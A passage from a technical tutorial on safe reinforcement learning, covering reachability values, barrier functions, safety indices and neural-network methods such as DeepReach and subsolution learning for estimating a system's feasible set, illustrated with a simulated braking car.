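The value is 1 at a violating state, $\gamma$ one step before a violation, and 0 if no violation ever comes. The factor $1-c(s)$ ends the recursion at the first violation, so later events don't affect the value. This recursion is also a contraction. Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that the plain rule and Fisac's rule from the previous section become identical when $c$ replaces $h$. Both then become the decay function's recursion.

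Learning either function requires only recorded transitions and labels showing which states violate the constraint, without a model of the dynamics or a measure of distance to the limit. To find the largest feasible set instead of one policy's, the recursion again replaces $F^\pi(s')$ with $\min_a F(s')$. With finitely many states and actions, the solution is zero exactly at the states from which some policy never violates the constraint, so both functions can in principle recover the largest feasible set.

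### How a small error hides a distant violation

Like the plain rule, the decay function gives every feasible state the value 0, which a neural network seldom outputs exactly. The 2023 paper uses a *safety critic*, a network that takes both a state and an action as input. Its last layer is a sigmoid, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can never output 0. An algorithm therefore has to treat every state with a value below some small threshold as feasible, and any threshold also admits infeasible states whose violations are far enough in the future.

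At $\gamma=0.99$, a network with an error of 0.01 can't detect a violation more than 458 steps away, the same limit as for the plain rule. Yang and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1, so any state whose violation is 230 or more steps away counts as feasible. They justify this for systems in which avoiding a violation for a limited number of steps is enough to avoid it forever, and they report no violations with this threshold in four classic control tasks.

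The braking car is such a system. A doomed car at 10 m/s violates the constraint within ten steps even under full braking. At this speed, the optimal decay function is therefore at least $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$ at the doomed states and 0 at the feasible ones, so any threshold between 0 and 0.90 separates them. A threshold works less well for a policy that never brakes. At 0.1 m/s and 5 m from the obstacle, this policy violates the constraint after 501 steps, and the decay value is 0.0065. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.01 would classify this state as feasible for the policy, although the car crashes 50 seconds later.

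The cost value function has the same weakness. If a violation lasts forever once it begins, the value $N$ steps earlier is $100\times 0.99^N$, which stays above 0.01 for 916 steps. But the network must now represent values up to 100, and an error of 1% of that range again hides every violation more than 458 steps away.

### When the same action can have different results

With random dynamics, such as gusts of wind or patches of ice, one starting state leads to many possible trajectories, and each has its own largest value of $h$. The average of these maxima does not show whether a policy is safe. Suppose policy A stops 3 m short of a limit in 90% of runs and overshoots it by 1 m in the other 10%. Its average is $-2.6$. Policy B stops 0.1 m short in 98% of runs and overshoots by 6 m in the other 2%, for an average of about $+0.02$. The sign of the average would classify A as feasible and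 B as infeasible, although A violates the constraint five times as often.

Ganai and colleagues define $h$ so that it is never negative, which prevents this cancellation. But the average is then zero only if a violation is impossible, and a random policy has some chance of a violation from most states. Nearly every state therefore has a positive value, which combines the probability of a violation with its size.

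The Bellman recursion does not even compute this average correctly. Suppose $h=1$ now, and the next and final state has $h=2$ or $h=0$ with equal probability. The largest values of $h$ on the two trajectories are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The recursion instead takes the larger of the present value, 1, and the average of the next values, also 1, so it returns 1.

Replacing $h$ by the 0/1 signal solves both problems. The largest $c$ on a trajectory is 1 if the trajectory contains a violation and 0 if it does not, so its average is the probability of ever violating the constraint:

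$$p^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}c(s_t)\Big],\qquad p^\pi(s)=\max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}\,[p^\pi(s')]\big\}.$$

The recursion is exact because both sides equal 1 if the present state violates the constraint, and otherwise the present state contributes 0 and only future states determine the value. Policies A and B now have values of 0.10 and 0.02, which ranks them correctly.

Like the undiscounted recursion for the reachability value, this one is not a contraction, and the function that equals 1 everywhere also satisfies it. Ganai and colleagues therefore train a discounted version, $\max\{c(s),\gamma p(s')\}$, on sampled transitions. With deterministic dynamics it equals the decay function. With random dynamics it converges to the average of $\gamma^N$, which is lower than the true probability whenever the violation is still in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of about 0.5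 can mean either an even chance of a violation in the next few steps or a certain violation 69 steps ahead.

The survey defines the best achievable probability of violation as the minimum over all policies, while the 2023 paper uses the probability under the policy with the lowest expected sum of violations. Suppose one option brings a certain violation lasting one step, and another brings a 50% chance of an equally severe violation lasting ten steps. The undiscounted expected sums are 1 and 5, so the policy with the lowest sum accepts the certain violation, even though the other option has a lower probability of violation. The two definitions agree wherever some policy has no chance of violating the constraint, and those states form the largest feasible set.

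### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $B$ takes the other approach and certifies a region. In discrete time, with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it must satisfy two conditions:

1. $B(s)>0$ wherever $h(s)>0$.
2. From every state, some available action achieves $B(s')\le(1-\alpha)B(s)$.

The general definition replaces $\alpha B(s)$ with an increasing function of $B(s)$ that is no larger in magnitude than $B(s)$. If $B(s)\le 0$, the action in condition 2 leads to a state with $B(s')\le 0$, and choosing such an action at each step keeps $B\le 0$ from then on. Condition 1 ensures that none of these states violates the constraint, so the set $\{B\le 0\}$ lies inside the largest feasible set.

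Condition 2 also applies to a system that has left the set, where $B$ is positive, and requires $B$ to shrink. Inside the set, it lets $B$ rise towards zero by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining margin at each step.

These conditions are inequalities to check, whereas the aggregating functions are found by solving an equation. Many functions can satisfy the conditions, and the definition does not favour the one with the largest set. Checking condition 2 also requires knowing what the available actions do at every state, which takes a model of the dynamics and knowledge of the action limits. Yang and colleagues consider this approach practical mainly for systems with few state variables and known dynamics. They add that finding a barrier function for the largest feasible set usually requires another tool, such as reachability analysis.

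The constraint function itself is often a poor barrier. For the simulated car with $B=h=-d$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the next distance is $d-0.1v$ whatever the car does, so condition 2 becomes $0.1v\le 0.1d$. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, no action can satisfy this, although the car could easily stop. Control theorists say such a constraint has high *relative degree*, meaning that the action affects only a higher time derivative of $h$. The usual remedy is to include the speed in $B$.

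### Safety indices

A *safety index*, which Liu and Tomizuka proposed in 2014, builds this remedy into its form. It adds time derivatives of $h$ to $h$ itself, with weights that the designer chooses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a nonlinear version for avoiding collisions:

$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}+kv.$$

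Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ is the speed of approach, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The designer tunes $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. At each step the action must achieve

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\mu,\ 0\}.$$

The index $\phi$ may rise as long as it stays at or below zero. When it is above zero, it must fall by at least $\mu$ per step until it reaches zero. If an action that meets this condition always exists, the system can remain in the states where both $\phi\le 0$ and $h\le 0$, and $\max\{\phi,h\}$ is a feasibility function for those states.

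Ma and colleagues prefer a safety index to a 0/1 signal because the signal penalises a policy only after a violation. They argue that once a policy becomes safe, the penalties stop and the learner loses what it had learned about the danger. The index rises before any violation, when the car approaches a hazard too fast. They train a network to predict $\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\mu,0\}$ from a state and an action. The prediction covers a single step, so training needs only the distance and speed of approach before and after each step, not estimates of later values.

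This method learns without a dynamics model, but its safety depends on knowledge of the dynamics. Ma and colleagues assume that every starting state has an action that meets the condition. Whether such an action exists depends on how fast the system can go and how hard it can brake. They take their rule for choosing the parameters from earlier work that uses such limits.

### Passing the test now and passing it forever

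An algorithm cannot directly check $h\le 0$ at infinitely many future steps, so it imposes a substitute constraint during training or planning, such as $h\le 0$ for the next $n$ steps or a condition on a barrier function. Yang and colleagues call this substitute the virtual-time constraint, and "training constraint" is a plainer name. It must be at least as strict as $h\le 0$ at the present step.

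A state is *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the training constraint from it. It is *endlessly feasible* if it and every later state are initially feasible whichever policies the system follows, as long as each policy satisfies the training constraint when the system uses it. The definition covers all permitted policies because the reward determines which one the algorithm will pick. A policy is endlessly feasible at a state if it satisfies the training constraint there and at every later state on its trajectory.

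Suppose the training constraint for the simulated car requires $d\ge 0$ for the next two steps. At 10 m/s the car covers at least 1.9 m in that time, so every state at that speed with a distance of 1.9 m or more is initially feasible. None of these states is endlessly feasible, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away, because the constraint allows the car to coast until it can no longer stop, and coasting earns more reward.

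Yang and colleagues prove that a looser training constraint admits more states now and keeps fewer of them safe forever. Take a loose and a strict training constraint, such that every policy that satisfies the strict one also satisfies the loose one. Assume that neither asks for more than the real constraint at all future steps. Write $I$ for the initially feasible states, $E$ for the endlessly feasible ones, and $S_f$ for the largest feasible set. Then

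$$E_{\text{loose}}\subseteq E_{\text{strict}}\subseteq S_f\subseteq I_{\text{strict}}\subseteq I_{\text{loose}}.$$

The right-hand half follows from the definitions, because a policy that never violates the real constraint satisfies the strict training constraint, and any policy that satisfies the strict constraint also satisfies the loose one.

The left-hand half relies on both $E$ sets lying inside $S_f$. They do because, from an endlessly feasible state, the system can stay forever among initially feasible states, which all satisfy $h\le 0$. From a state in $E_{\text{loose}}$, every policy that satisfies the loose constraint leads to another state in $E_{\text{loose}}$, and this includes every policy that satisfies the strict constraint. Each state reached this way lies in $S_f$, and therefore in $I_{\text{strict}}$, so a policy that satisfies the strict constraint is always available.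 The starting state therefore belongs to $E_{\text{strict}}$.

The experiments with the planning controller match the theorem. As Yang and colleagues lengthened the constraint horizon from 2 to 10 steps, fewer states were initially feasible, and the controller kept more of them safe forever. The smallest initially feasible distances equal the limits from the trimming procedure. At 10 m/s, these limits reach the exact boundary of 5.5 m after ten steps.

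Even so, a ten-step horizon can permit an unsafe choice. From 6.4 m at 10 m/s, the car can coast for one step and then brake fully without violating the constraint during those ten steps. But coasting takes it to 5.4 m, where it can no longer avoid a violation. A horizon of eleven steps rules out coasting from 6.4 m.

A feasibility function removes the gap between initial and endless feasibility. Suppose the training constraint is $F^\pi(s)\le 0$, where $F^\pi$ is an exact aggregating function for the policy being trained. Any policy that satisfies this constraint at the current state never violates the safety constraint, so the initially and endlessly feasible states are the same and form the largest feasible set. If $F$ instead comes from an earlier, fixed policy, and the constraint is $F\le 0$ at the current and next states, the initially and endlessly feasible states form only that policy's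 feasible set. Algorithms that work this way have to enlarge the set in rounds. With a valid barrier function, the two kinds of feasibility coincide on $\{B\le 0\}$, which may be much smaller than the largest feasible set.

### Hand-made constraints on the braking car

The theorem covers training constraints that are looser than the real one. Constraints can also be too strict, and Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the barrier $B=-d+kv^2$. They also test a safety index with $\sigma=0.12$, $d_{\min}=0$, $n=0.5$ and $k=0.23$. The table compares the smallest distance in metres that each function accepts, calculated from its formula, with the distance the simulated car needs.

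| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed | Barrier, k = 0.5 | Barrier, k = 0.05 | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 50 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 21 | 200 | 20 | 22.3 |

With $k=0.5$, the barrier requires 50 m at 10 m/s, about nine times what the car needs, and the controller brakes immediately when it could safely have waited. Reducing $k$ to 0.05 lowers the required distance to 5 m, the continuous-time stopping distance.

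In the simulation, however, the function with $k=0.05$ is not a valid barrier. Under full braking from a speed of 1 m/s or more, it changes in one step by

$$0.1v+0.05\big((v-1)^2-v^2\big)=0.05.$$

$B$ rises by 0.05 at every step even when the car brakes as hard as it can, so a car that starts at $B=0$ leaves the set immediately. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose $\alpha=0.1$ without verifying condition 2. Adding $v/20$, the extra term in the simulation's boundary, cancels the rise. The error is small, but a barrier function is supposed to guarantee safety, and this one would classify as safe a car that is certain to crash.

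The safety index avoids the problem by being slightly conservative. At speeds of 1 m/s or more, full braking from any state in its set keeps the car in the set. This fails with other parameters, such as $n=2$ and $k=5$. With these, the edge of the set at 10 m/s is 7.1 m from the obstacle, which is far enough to stop, but one step of full braking from there raises the index from 0 to about 8, so no action meets the condition. Yang and colleagues found that with these parameters fewer states were endlessly feasible than initially feasible, which they attribute to a violated design rule.

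Two functions that mark the same set can still lead to different driving. At $k=0.05$ the barrier equals the continuous-time reachability value, but the constraints built on them differ. The reachability constraint requires only that the next value be at most zero, so a car at 10 m/s may coast until it is 6 m away. The barrier constraint with $\alpha=0.1$ also limits how fast the value rises, so the car must start braking at 15 m. The safety index allows any rise up to zero, so it behaves like the reachability constraint here. Braking earlier lowers the reward but leaves more room for errors in the model.

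On a harder task, Yang and colleagues steered a unicycle around a disc of radius 0.5 m. A learned reachability network gave a clearly larger feasible set than the barrier $0.7-d-k\dot d$, where $d$ is the distance to the disc's centre and $\dot d$ its rate of change. Some runs that started outside the barrier's set still avoided the disc. Part of the difference comes from the barrier's safety margin, which keeps the unicycle at least 0.7 m from the centre unless it is moving away.

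Hand-made barriers can also fail to prevent violations. In the four classic control tasks, Yang and colleagues trained one algorithm with hand-made barriers and another with a learned decay function. The first violated the constraint in 0%, 4%, 9% or 31% of test runs, depending on the task, while the second had no violations. These results also count against the argument that a policy trained on a 0/1 signal cannot become fully safe. They do not isolate the effect of the function, because the two algorithms also updated their policies differently.

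The two families can be combined. Yang and colleagues' tutorial describes a method from 2024 that learns a decay function, uses it to label states as feasible or infeasible, and then fits a barrier function to the labels. The decay function gives a large feasible set without a model of the dynamics, and the barrier function's value changes gradually as the system approaches the edge of the set.

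## Training neural networks to estimate the reachability value

The simplest way to store a reachability value is a table with one number for each state. For the braking car, a grid of 100 distances and 100 speeds has 10,000 cells. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells by 100, so a system with six variables needs $10^{12}$ cells, or four terabytes at four bytes per cell.

Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about six variables. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put it at five and mention attempts at seven, on grids so coarse that numerical errors quickly built up. Because the computation is slow, engineers often do it in advance, as Shih, Meier and Rai note in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*. The result becomes inaccurate if the robot's real dynamics differ from the model.

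For small systems, solving on a grid is often better than training a neural network. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) reports grid solve times of at most a quarter of a second for a problem with three state variables. Researchers can also use grid solutions as the correct answers when testing other methods.

In larger systems, a neural network can replace the table. A network with 250,000 weights takes up about one megabyte, and each additional state variable adds only one input. Researchers can fit the weights to recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics, or to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation if they have a model.

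### Learning a safety critic from transitions

A safety critic $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, estimates the worst violation that follows if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. Its training data are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the value of $h$ and the next state $s'$. With Fisac's discounted rule, the target for one transition is

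$$y=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\Big\},$$

and training minimises the average squared difference between estimate and target:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

This is *temporal-difference learning*, which uses the estimate at one time step to correct the estimate at the step before. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

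Suppose the simulated car is 7 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and coasts for one step, which brings it to 6 m. If the network correctly values the best next action at −0.5, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is $0.01\times(-7)+0.99\times(-0.5)=-0.565$, slightly below the true value of −0.5. These small reductions add up along the trajectory. For a speed of 10 m/s, even a perfectly trained critic would place the boundary at 5.28 m instead of 5.5 m, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it would be at 3.72 m. Training therefore often starts with a low $\gamma$, for fast convergence, and raises it later.

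The target contains $\bar\theta$ instead of $\theta$ because it comes from a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. After each update, the copy moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current weights:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\bar\theta+\tau\theta.$$

Without a separate copy of the network to compute targets, each update would also change its own target, because neighbouring states share the same weights. The estimates could then drive each other up or down.

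The minimum over actions is easy to compute for a car that only brakes, but a robot with 12 motors and ten settings for each has $10^{12}$ possible actions. The usual solution is a second network, the *actor*, which takes a state and outputs a single action. Training adjusts the actor to lower the critic's estimate for that action, and the target uses this estimate in place of the minimum. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method of this kind for systems with many state variables. Its backup actor supplies the actions for the target, while a separate policy optimizes for reward.

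The actor can bias the critic in either direction. If the actor misses the safest action, the target is too high and feasible states may look infeasible. But if the critic's estimates are noisy, the actor tends to find actions whose violations the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages about −0.08, so a state on the boundary looks safely inside the set. *FAITH* recommends training several critics and adding noise to the target's actions to improve accuracy. Using several critics counters the underestimation if the target uses the highest of their estimates.

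### From a simulated cheetah to a humanoid

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues checked a learned critic against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The largest system was the half-cheetah, a running robot. According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac's team used the reachability value as the critic for REINFORCE on this robot and on a lunar lander. REINFORCE is an early policy-gradient algorithm that needs fresh trajectories from the current policy, whereas methods such as *FAITH* can reuse old transitions from a *replay buffer*.

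The number of state variables has also grown. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists a model-free method for a fighter jet with 17 variables and methods for robots with 76 and 112, where laser distance readings make up part of the state. Training can handle systems this large, but the accuracy of the learned sets can't be checked against a grid solution, because grid methods can't handle that many variables.

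Chen and colleagues' multi-step update gives much earlier warnings than a one-step target. On simulated flat ground, their network for the humanoid robot had already given a warning for an average of 99.98% of the time before a fall, compared with 22% for Fisac's one-step rule after the same number of training steps.

Bootstrapping still matters in the multi-step method. Without it ($\delta=0$), the solution on the chain of states from the section on discounting is $2\lambda^N-1$. At $\lambda=0.99$ this equals the solution of Fisac's rule at $\gamma=0.99$, so the horizon drops from 167 steps back to 69. In the experiments, lowering $\delta$ from 0.99 to 0.5 also raised the false-safe rate on simulated flat ground from 0.2% to 17.5%.

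### DeepReach: fitting the differential equation

DeepReach needs no transitions. Bansal and Tomlin train a network $V_\theta(s,t)$ to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality itself, using formulas for the dynamics and known limits on the actions and disturbances. With the signs used here, the *residual* at a state and time is

$$R_\theta(s,t)=\max\Big\{h-V_\theta,\ \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+\min_a\max_w\nabla_sV_\theta\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}.$$

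The exact solution has a residual of zero wherever its derivatives exist. The loss combines the size of the residual with the error at the final time $T$, where the correct answer is simply $h$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|V_\theta(s,T)-h(s)\big|+\beta\,\big|R_\theta(s,t)\big|\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ weights the residual. The final-time term is needed because constant functions can also satisfy the equation. For many mechanical systems, the minimum and maximum have a closed form, so training does not need an actor.

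The software computes the derivatives by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers. This gives the network's exact slope at any state without a grid of neighbouring points. But the network's slopes must be accurate as well as its values, and in most common networks they are not. A network with *ReLU* units, which output the larger of zero and their input, is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces.

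For the continuous-time car, the true value is $v^2/20-d$. A piecewise-linear function that matches it at speeds 3 m/s apart is off by at most about 11 cm, but its slope in $v$ is off by up to 0.15. Under full braking at 10 m/s², this slope error produces a residual of up to 1.5 m/s, although the residual of the true value is zero.

DeepReach uses a sine as its activation function. The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is a shifted sine, so the network's slopes can vary as smoothly as its values. Replacing the sine with ReLU or either of two other common functions made the mean squared error about ten times higher. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, later reported success with other activation functions on problems with three and nine state variables.

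Training starts at the final time and works backwards. For the first 10,000 iterations (60,000 for the larger systems), the network learns only the values at the final time, $V_\theta(s,T)=h(s)$. Over the next 100,000 iterations, training gradually extends to earlier times, so the network can build on the values it has already learned for later times. Each iteration uses about 65,000 states drawn at random.

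In the three- and six-variable tests, one vehicle chases another, and both move at 0.75 m/s. The pursuer tries to come within 25 cm of the other vehicle, which tries to avoid this for one second.

| Test system | State variables | Training time | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position | 3 | 16 hours | 0.00019 |
| Two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours | 0.00021 |
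| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours | no exact solution |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours | no exact solution |

An error of 0.00019 corresponds to a typical error of 1.4 cm. In the three-variable system, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. This figure appears to combine unsafe states classified as safe with safe states classified as unsafe, so it does not measure how dangerous the errors were.

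The six-variable test uses redundant variables to describe the same chase. Bansal and Tomlin take the small increase in training time as evidence that training time depends on the complexity of the value function rather than the number of variables. Since the value function was equally complex in both versions, the test does not show how training time changes when a larger system is also more complicated. They do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

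The nine-variable test showed why a large system can need a joint solution. One vehicle chases two others, and the usual shortcut is to compute an unsafe set for each pair and combine them. This misses states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. In a simulated run from one such state, the evaders collided. In another run, which started just outside the learned unsafe set, they narrowly escaped. Both runs are consistent with the learned set, but two trajectories are weak evidence of its accuracy across nine dimensions.

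### How the two methods fail

A safety critic can learn from a simulator or robot without equations for its dynamics, but only about situations in its data. DeepReach can train on any state, including a full-speed crash, without collecting data from it. Its formula also includes the worst possible disturbance, while a critic would need data in which an adversary acts. However, DeepReach's accuracy depends on the dynamics equations it is given, and its result covers only the chosen time horizon.

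Neither method guarantees a correct set. For a value built from discounted running costs, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the solutions of value iteration approach the solution of the differential equation as the time step shrinks. This result does not bound the error of a trained network. *FAITH* therefore treats its critic as a practical estimate, not a certificate. A small average residual does not certify DeepReach's solution either, because a few states with large residuals hardly affect the average.

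Those bad states are often near the boundary, where training data can be scarce. Suppose we sample the braking car's distance evenly between 0 and 50 m. At each speed up to 30 m/s, only about 0.4% of the samples lie within 10 cm of the boundary, or about 260 out of 65,000. A critic can have even fewer samples there if its data come from a policy that always brakes early.

Scarce data can also make a network forget what it had learned about danger once the policy becomes safer. *FAITH* uses a large replay buffer to keep unsafe and near-boundary transitions while the policy changes. In DeepReach, training at earlier times can disturb the values learned for the final time. Singh, Feng and Bansal removed this risk in 2025 by building the final condition into the network's output. One way to do so is to write

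$$V_\theta(s,t)=h(s)+(T-t)\,g_\theta(s,t),$$

where $g_\theta$ is the raw output of the network. At $t=T$ the second term vanishes, so the value equals $h$ whatever the weights are.

Errors also spread to earlier states. If a critic underestimates the violation that follows from one state, the error enters the target for the state before it, and so on. When the future value determines the maximum, discounting with $\gamma=0.99$ shrinks the error by only 1% per step. DeepReach can spread errors in a similar way, because its values at earlier times depend on those at later times.

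### Training that prefers cautious errors

The usual residual loss treats dangerous and cautious errors alike. For the continuous-time car, which needs 5 m to stop from 10 m/s, the incorrect value functions $0.055v^2-d$ and $0.045v^2-d$ give stopping distances of 5.5 m and 4.5 m. Under full braking at that speed, the first value falls at 1 m/s and the second rises at 1 m/s. Both residuals have magnitude 1, so the loss penalises the two functions equally, although only the second leads to a crash.

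Jang and Xiao prove that solving the equation can itself produce errors in the dangerous direction. Their theorem covers systems without disturbances and functions that have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, equal $h$ at the final time, and satisfy the equation at almost every state. The value such a function gives is at or below the true one, so any misclassified states are false-safe. The equation can fail only at kinks, which random samples practically never hit, and a kink of the wrong shape can only lower the value. (The undiscounted discrete-time equation applies at every state, and its wrong solutions are too high instead.) The theorem assumes a perfect fit away from the kinks, but a real network also has other errors, which can raise or lower the value.

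Their remedy is *subsolution learning*, which replaces the equation with two inequalities. With the signs used here, the learned value $\hat V$ must satisfy

$$\hat V\ge h,\qquad G=\frac{\partial\hat V}{\partial t}+\min_a\nabla_s\hat V\cdot f(s,a)\le 0\quad\text{wherever }\hat V\le 0.$$

If both hold, the best action from any state with $\hat V\le 0$ keeps $\hat V$, and therefore $h$, at or below zero until the final time. The function $0.055v^2-d$ passes this test and $0.045v^2-d$ fails it. (The name comes from the opposite sign convention. With the signs used here, mathematicians would call $\hat V$ a supersolution.)

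A function that calls every state infeasible also passes, so the training needs a reason to enlarge the set. Among all functions that satisfy the inequalities, the true value is the lower limit at feasible states. Jang and Xiao therefore push $\hat V$ down and penalise it only where the second inequality fails:

$$L=\mathbb{E}[\hat V]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\{0,\ G+\mu\}^2\Big].$$

The constant $\mu=0.02$ sets a small required margin, and $\rho$ is adjusted during training to keep the share of violations near a chosen target. The form of the output enforces the first inequality, apart from some smoothing of $h$. The first half of training uses the ordinary equality loss to bring the network close to the solution, and the second half uses the one-sided loss.

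To find rare dangerous cases, the method also searches for states and obstacle arrangements where the inequality fails, then trains again on the worst ones. On two million new test points, this search reduced the share of violations from 0.22% to 0.08%. Training on extra random samples instead reduced it only to 0.16%.

### One network for changing obstacles

DeepReach needs a newly trained network whenever the obstacles move. To avoid this, several groups use *conditioned* networks, which take the obstacles as an additional input. Jang and Xiao combine this idea with their one-sided loss. They observe that a car moving at 0.6 length units per second can travel only 0.6 units within a one-second horizon. If $h$ never falls below −0.2, an obstacle more than 0.8 units away cannot affect the value. The network therefore needs only nearby obstacles as input, and it can work in scenes much larger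 than those it was trained on.

One such network was tested on a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and steers to avoid obstacles. Across nine kinds of scene, the car had no collisions, and the network labeled no unsafe states as safe beyond the error tolerance of the grid solution. It identified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the feasible set. Six other methods labeled unsafe states as safe or had collisions in at least one kind of scene, with collision rates of up to 14.6%. The network accepts at most six nearby obstacles, and any others are merged into larger circles. With eight obstacles, it identified only 86% of the feasible set.

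A separate test isolates the effect of the loss. Training with only the equality loss missed 0.69% of the feasible set, but it led to false-safe states and a collision rate of 0.14%. Training with the one-sided loss missed slightly more of the feasible set, 0.89%, but led to no false-safe states or collisions.

Some collisions come from the controller rather than the learned set. After 48 minutes of training per scene, DeepReach had no false-safe states in eight test scenes, but up to 0.7% of its runs still ended in a collision. Even the grid solution led to collisions in up to 0.2% of runs, because its set reaches the boundary, where the time step size matters. So part of subsolution learning's advantage probably comes from leaving a small margin.

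The second system was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid. The table gives the share of runs from supposedly feasible states that ended in a collision within one second. The figures in brackets give the share of a reference set that each method recovered. This set contains the states from which at least one of 1,027 fixed action sequences avoided every obstacle. The earlier conditioned network combines methods by Borquez and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues.

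| Scene | DeepReach, trained for each scene | Earlier conditioned network | Jang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 0.10% (100%) | 0.05% (99.8%) | 0.004% (99.5%) |
| Many obstacles | 0.29% (99.7%) | 0.60% (99.0%) | 0.16% (79.3%) |
| Large room | 13.2% (99.8%) | 0.18% (97.8%) | 0.025% (96.4%) |

DeepReach's 13.2% is mainly due to its controller. At least 99.3% of the states it classified as feasible in the large room were in the reference set, so a safe sequence of actions existed, but the controller did not find it. The controller depends on the slopes of the value function, which can be wrong even where the sign of the value is right. The comparison also puts DeepReach at a disadvantage, because it had the same training budget for a room with nine times the floor area.

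The one-sided loss alone did not outperform the earlier conditioned network. With the 0.1% violation target from the car experiments, Jang and Xiao's method collided in 0.16% of runs with few obstacles, compared with 0.11% for the earlier network over the same full set of scenes. Lowering the target to 0.01% reduced its collision rate to 0.010%. The second inequality is still a training goal that the network can violate, and Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee. Their theory also omits disturbances such as wind, which DeepReach can handle.

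The one-second horizon also limits these results. The quadrotor can change its vertical speed by at most 1 m/s each second. If it is 1.6 m above the floor and sinking at 2 m/s, full thrust keeps it off the floor for one second, so the state counts as feasible. But it is then 10 cm above the floor, still sinking at 1 m/s, and needs 50 cm to stop, so it will hit the floor.

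## Learning the feasible set from recorded data and camera images

Interaction corrects a safety critic's mistakes, because when the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the actor tries it and the resulting violation enters the training data. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past behaviour. This avoids new accidents during training, but the robot cannot try an unrecorded action to find out what would happen.

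The minimum in the Bellman equation makes this a serious problem. As the previous section explained, it tends to select actions whose violations the critic underestimates. Here it also includes actions that are not in the data, for which the network can only extrapolate. The errors can be large enough to make a state look feasible when a violation is unavoidable, and no new data is collected to correct them.

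A second problem is that careful operators can keep violations out of the data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots whose operators step in just before a collision. The record then ends in states that satisfy the constraint but would lead to a collision without the operator's help. If the data only mark whether a violation occurred, and none did, then $h$ has the same negative value everywhere and the learned set contains every state.

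### A minimum over recorded actions only

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, addressed the first problem with a method called FISOR. It trains a critic $Q_h(s,a)$ together with a second network $V_h(s)$, which approximates the critic's minimum over the recorded actions. With $u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$, the loss for the second network is

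$$L(V_h)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1(u>0)\big|\,u^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbf 1(u>0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.9$, a recorded action has weight 0.9 if its value is below $V_h$ and 0.1 if it is above. The fitted $V_h$ is therefore an *expectile*, here an average weighted toward the low values. The critic's target is Fisac's rule with $V_h(s')$ in place of the minimum, so training never evaluates an unrecorded action.

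If half the recorded actions in a state have the value −1 and half have +1, the ordinary average is 0 and the minimum is −1. Minimizing the loss gives −0.8 at $\tau=0.9$ and −0.98 at $\tau=0.99$. This approximation of the minimum is worse when safe actions are rare. With these two values and $\tau=0.9$, a state counts as feasible only if at least 10% of its recorded actions are safe.

The benchmark data mark violations but contain no distances, so Zheng and colleagues set $h=-1$ at safe states and $h=25$ at violating ones. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero. The large value also lets Fisac's rule with $\gamma=0.99$ detect a permanent violation up to 324 steps ahead on the chain of states from the section on discounting, compared with 68 when $h$ rises only to +1. But it also raises the expectile more, so with recorded values of −1 and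 25, about 74% of the actions must be safe for the state to count as feasible.

### Separate aims inside and outside the set

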